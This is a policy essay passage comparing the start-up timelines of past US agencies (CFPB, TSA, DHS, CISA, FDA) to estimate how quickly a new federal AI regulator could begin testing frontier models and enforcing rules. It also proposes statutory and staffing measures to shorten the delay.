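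The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's most important early rule required lenders to check that borrowers could repay their mortgages. The bureau issued it on 10 January 2013 and gave lenders a year to prepare, according to Orrick's *CFPB Issues Ability to Repay Qualified Mortgage Rule* (2013). Six more mortgage rules followed within ten days. The seven rules totalled more than 3,000 pages, and some took effect as early as June 2013 (National Mortgage Professional, *CFPB Publishes Ability-to-Repay Rule*).

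The bureau had a strong reason to finish by January 2013. If it had missed the deadline, the statute's mortgage requirements would still have taken effect, but without the definitions and exemptions that lenders wanted, so the industry had little to gain from delay.

### The race to hire airport screeners

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It gave the agency one year to replace private passenger screeners at every commercial airport with federal employees, and until the end of 2002 to do the same for baggage screeners. The TSA began with 12 employees and met both deadlines, hiring about 5,000 screeners a week at the peak.

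Hiring quickly was expensive for the TSA. It asked companies to bid for the recruitment work before it knew how many screeners it needed. NCS Pearson offered to hire 30,000 screeners for $104 million, using its existing offices. Within a month of signing the contract, the TSA decided applicants should not have to travel more than two hours from their local airports, and told the company to open about 150 temporary centres. The government eventually paid $741 million, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005). That was about $13,000 for each screener hired, compared with about $3,500 in the original plan.

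The cost rose partly because the TSA needed far more screeners than NCS Pearson had planned for, and more applicants failed the tests than the company had expected. But government auditors found $298 million of costs without adequate records, and the inspector general blamed part of the increase on the agency's planning and management.

The TSA also let some screeners start work before it had checked their criminal records. At the end of May 2003, more than half of all screeners still had at least one background check outstanding, and contractors had left more than 500 boxes of documents unprocessed for months. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) reports that the TSA had cleared most of the backlog by October 2003.

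An AI regulator would need perhaps a few hundred specialists, so it would not have to recruit on this scale. But skipping background checks would be more dangerous, because its testers could see unreleased models and secret information about weapons. In 2002 the standard time for a top-secret background investigation was 120 days. If that is still the standard, a specialist hired on opening day could not run classified tests for about four months.

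### Merging 22 bodies into one department

The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it, and most of its 22 component bodies joined that March. It could open quickly because those bodies kept working. Customs officers, for example, had the same jobs and enforced mostly the same rules as before.

Combining the components took much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) put the merger on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2003. It later narrowed the entry, but the department's IT and financial management were still on the list in March 2025, according to GAO's *Key Areas for DHS Action and Congressional Oversight* (2025). The department also began a project in 2003 to replace its duplicate personnel systems and paper records, and GAO's *Actions Needed to Address Longstanding Gaps in Human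 Resources IT* describes the gaps that remained.

The high-risk list doesn't show that the department was slow to start work, and a department with a budget of about $60 billion would probably have management problems even without a merger. An AI regulator built around CAISI would have far less to combine. But if Congress also added teams from the National Security Agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), their separate computer systems and security rules could cause similar problems.

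### Why some bodies started faster

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened even faster than the consumer bureau, about 100 days after President Ford signed the law that created it. It inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff and rules, so it could keep licensing plants. The consumer bureau inherited rules too, but it had to persuade people at other agencies to join, and its most important powers were new.

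The TSA's speed came from money and public pressure. After the attacks, Congress was willing to pay almost anything to meet the deadline, and travellers could see whether federal screeners had arrived at their airport. Congress also let the agency hire and fire screeners outside the usual civil service rules and issue urgent security rules without first seeking public comment.

Most regulators can't easily skip public comments. Extra funding can help a regulator hire more lawyers, but a 60-day comment period still takes 60 days. AI tools could help officials sort through thousands of comments, though companies can also use AI to write longer ones.

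### A cyber-incident rule that took more than four years

Setting a deadline for a rule does not guarantee that an agency will finish it on time. On 15 March 2022 President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires companies in fields such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The requirement does not apply until CISA writes a rule. Congress gave the agency two years to propose one and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

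CISA published its proposal slightly late, in April 2024, but missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. In July 2026 it expected to finish the rule in September (Nextgov, 2026, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*). It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October for review, which was still under way in November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Missing the deadline had no automatic consequence, so companies outside the federal government could still choose whether to report.

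The hardest part was deciding which incidents and companies to cover. CISA estimated that its proposal would apply to more than 300,000 organisations, many of which asked for a narrower rule or closer alignment with other reporting rules. The Institute for Security and Technology expects a similar dispute over what counts as a "critical safety incident" in AI. An AI regulator should find the rule easier to write because it would cover only a few frontier developers, but Congress could save it years by defining the incidents in the statute.

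CISA had other problems that an AI regulator might face. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding delayed CISA's public meetings on the rule in spring 2026. That September the agency still had hundreds of critical vacancies, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

The CISA example weakens the argument that Congress should give AI oversight to an existing department because a new regulator would take too long to start work. CISA had existed since 2018 and was part of a large department. The Commerce Department would avoid some of the work of setting up a new agency, but it would face the same hiring problems, public comments and White House review.

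### An AI law signed in July 2027

Suppose Congress passes a law creating a standalone AI regulator and the president signs it in July 2027. If the regulator took as long as the consumer bureau at every stage, its calendar would look like this:

| Milestone | Consumer bureau | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Law signed | July 2010 | July 2027 |
| Doors open | July 2011 | July 2028 |
| Temporary head takes office | January 2012 | January 2029 |
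| First penalty | July 2012 | July 2029 |
| First major rule issued | January 2013 | January 2030 |
| Head confirmed | July 2013 | July 2030 |
| First major rule in force | January 2014 | January 2031 |

The regulator would open during a presidential election campaign, and a new president would take office six months later. New presidents usually freeze unfinished rules, and this one could also choose a different head for the regulator. The consumer bureau, by contrast, operated under the same president throughout its first five years.

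Some of these stages could go faster for an AI regulator. A few large developers would not need the year that thousands of mortgage lenders needed to prepare for a rule. Since the Senate changed its procedures in 2013, a simple majority can confirm a nominee, so the minority can no longer block one for two years as it did with Cordray.

Other stages could take longer. According to an article on Mondaq, the Federal Reserve had proposed a version of the mortgage rule more than 20 months before the bureau finished it, so the bureau had a draft to work from. An AI regulator would have no such draft, and no binding federal rules to enforce while it wrote its first. If it published its first proposal a year after opening, and that rule then took as long as the mortgage rule did, the rule would take effect in early 2032. It would also be harder for a president to fill the post if the Senate blocked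 a nominee, because the Supreme Court's 2014 ruling prevents recess appointments while the Senate is holding brief sessions.

Putting the work in an existing department would save at most the first year of the setup timeline. It might also avoid a fight over appointing a new head, though Trahan's November plan for the Commerce Department would also require the Senate to confirm one.

#### How many models would come out first?

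In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. By November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter. If five developers each released four frontier models a year, they would release 70 between July 2027 and January 2031. Rules based on the models of 2028 could be badly out of date before they took effect.

Some forecasts make the delay look much worse. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed development. A regulator that took as long to set up as the consumer bureau would open the following year.

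Until recently, the group expected this to happen later, so Congress shouldn't plan around one date. But even if the forecast were several years too early, the consumer bureau's timeline would be a poor one to follow, because the first major rule would arrive at about the same time as the systems it was supposed to control. A late regulator could still be useful for later models.

### What happens when tests run late

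A regulator can open on time and still have too few people to test every model. The law then needs to specify whether a developer may release a model that the regulator has not finished testing.

OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would allow a model's release even if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Safety would depend on staffing, and an administration could speed up releases by leaving jobs at CAISI unfilled.

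Suppose five developers release a total of 20 models a year, and CAISI has two teams that each take 30 days to test a model. Together the teams can test about 24 models a year, which is enough. But competitors often release models close together. If all five developers submit a model in the same week and the deadline is 30 days, CAISI can finish only two in time, and the developers could release the other three untested.

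American drug law once had a similar clause. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. Under the old law, keeping thalidomide off the American market had depended on one official's willingness to keep asking for more evidence.

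Requiring approval has a drawback too, because a regulator short of staff would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. The institute suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses a deadline. In the example, a 30-day extension would let it test two more models, and a second extension would let it test the fifth. Congress could also start the testing period only when the developer has handed over everything the testers need, so that a company couldn't gain by sending documents late.

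The regulator could charge fees to hire more testers when the queue grows. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviews since 1992, and its review times roughly halved over the following decade. The agency has target dates for its reviews, but a drug is not automatically approved if the agency misses one.

### How Congress could shorten the wait

The quickest way to reduce the delay is to put the regulator's first duties for developers in the statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could fine Capital One before its mortgage rules took effect because Congress had already banned deceptive practices. An AI statute could require developers to publish safety plans, report defined incidents and give government testers access to their models, and set fines for breaking these rules.

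The fines in Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply directly, as would its ban on releases by developers who don't take part in government testing. The Energy Department would have 90 days to create the testing programme and 360 days to recommend permanent oversight. But the bill does not delay the ban until the programme opens, so developers could break the law by releasing a system before there is a programme to join. It also doesn't require them to pass the tests or wait for the results. Congress could fix both problems by adding a few sentences.

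Duties in a statute are hard to update, so Congress could also order the regulator to issue temporary rules quickly and ask for comments afterwards. This can put duties on companies quickly, but the regulator still needs enough staff to check compliance. Congress took this approach to chemical plant security in October 2006, giving the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue rules. The department issued them the following April, but five years later it had not approved a single plant's final security plan, largely because it lacked trained staff and a workable review process.

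CAISI could lend the new regulator staff to fill part of that gap. They could begin compulsory tests on the day the president signed the law, while the regulator found offices and hired its own people. The loan would need a fixed length, because the Commerce Secretary could otherwise recall the testers during a dispute. It would also need to include managers who understand government hiring and contracts. The TSA borrowed many executives from private companies in 2002, and most had little experience with federal purchasing.

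New hiring powers would mainly speed up recruitment. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the fast hiring methods in OpenAI's blueprint would not close the gap between government and industry pay.

Congress could avoid another vacancy like the CFPB's by naming an official who would use all the regulator's powers until the Senate confirmed a head. That official should come from outside the Commerce Department. Otherwise, a president who preferred Commerce's control could keep it by never nominating anyone.

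#### Adding duties in stages

A new regulator could begin with the easiest work and take on more as it hired. OpenAI's blueprint proposes this for CAISI, with evaluations becoming compulsory only after the office has enough expertise and capacity. The blueprint sets no date for this, so an underfunded CAISI might never reach that stage. The European Union did set dates, with duties for general-purpose models starting in August 2025 and the Commission's power to enforce them a year later.

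For an American law signed in July 2027, a faster schedule might be:

| When | What would start |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports, access for CAISI's testers, and emergency orders from the interim head |
| January 2028 | Temporary rules on testing and security |
| July 2028 | The regulator opens with CAISI's transferred staff and its own budget |
| July 2029 | Compulsory tests before release, with an extension if the regulator runs late |
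| January 2030 | Final rules replace the temporary ones |

Published plans can come first because several developers already write them and California requires them. Tests for loss of control will take longer because researchers still disagree about how to measure it. The temporary rules should expire if the regulator doesn't replace them, but not so soon that companies could end them by delaying the final rules in court.

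If Congress preempted state laws as soon as the president signed the bill, but left the federal duties to a rule that took effect in 2031, developers could go more than three years without binding rules on the risks those laws covered. That is another reason to keep each state duty in force until the matching federal one begins. Companies that wanted a single national standard would then have a reason to help the regulator finish its rules.
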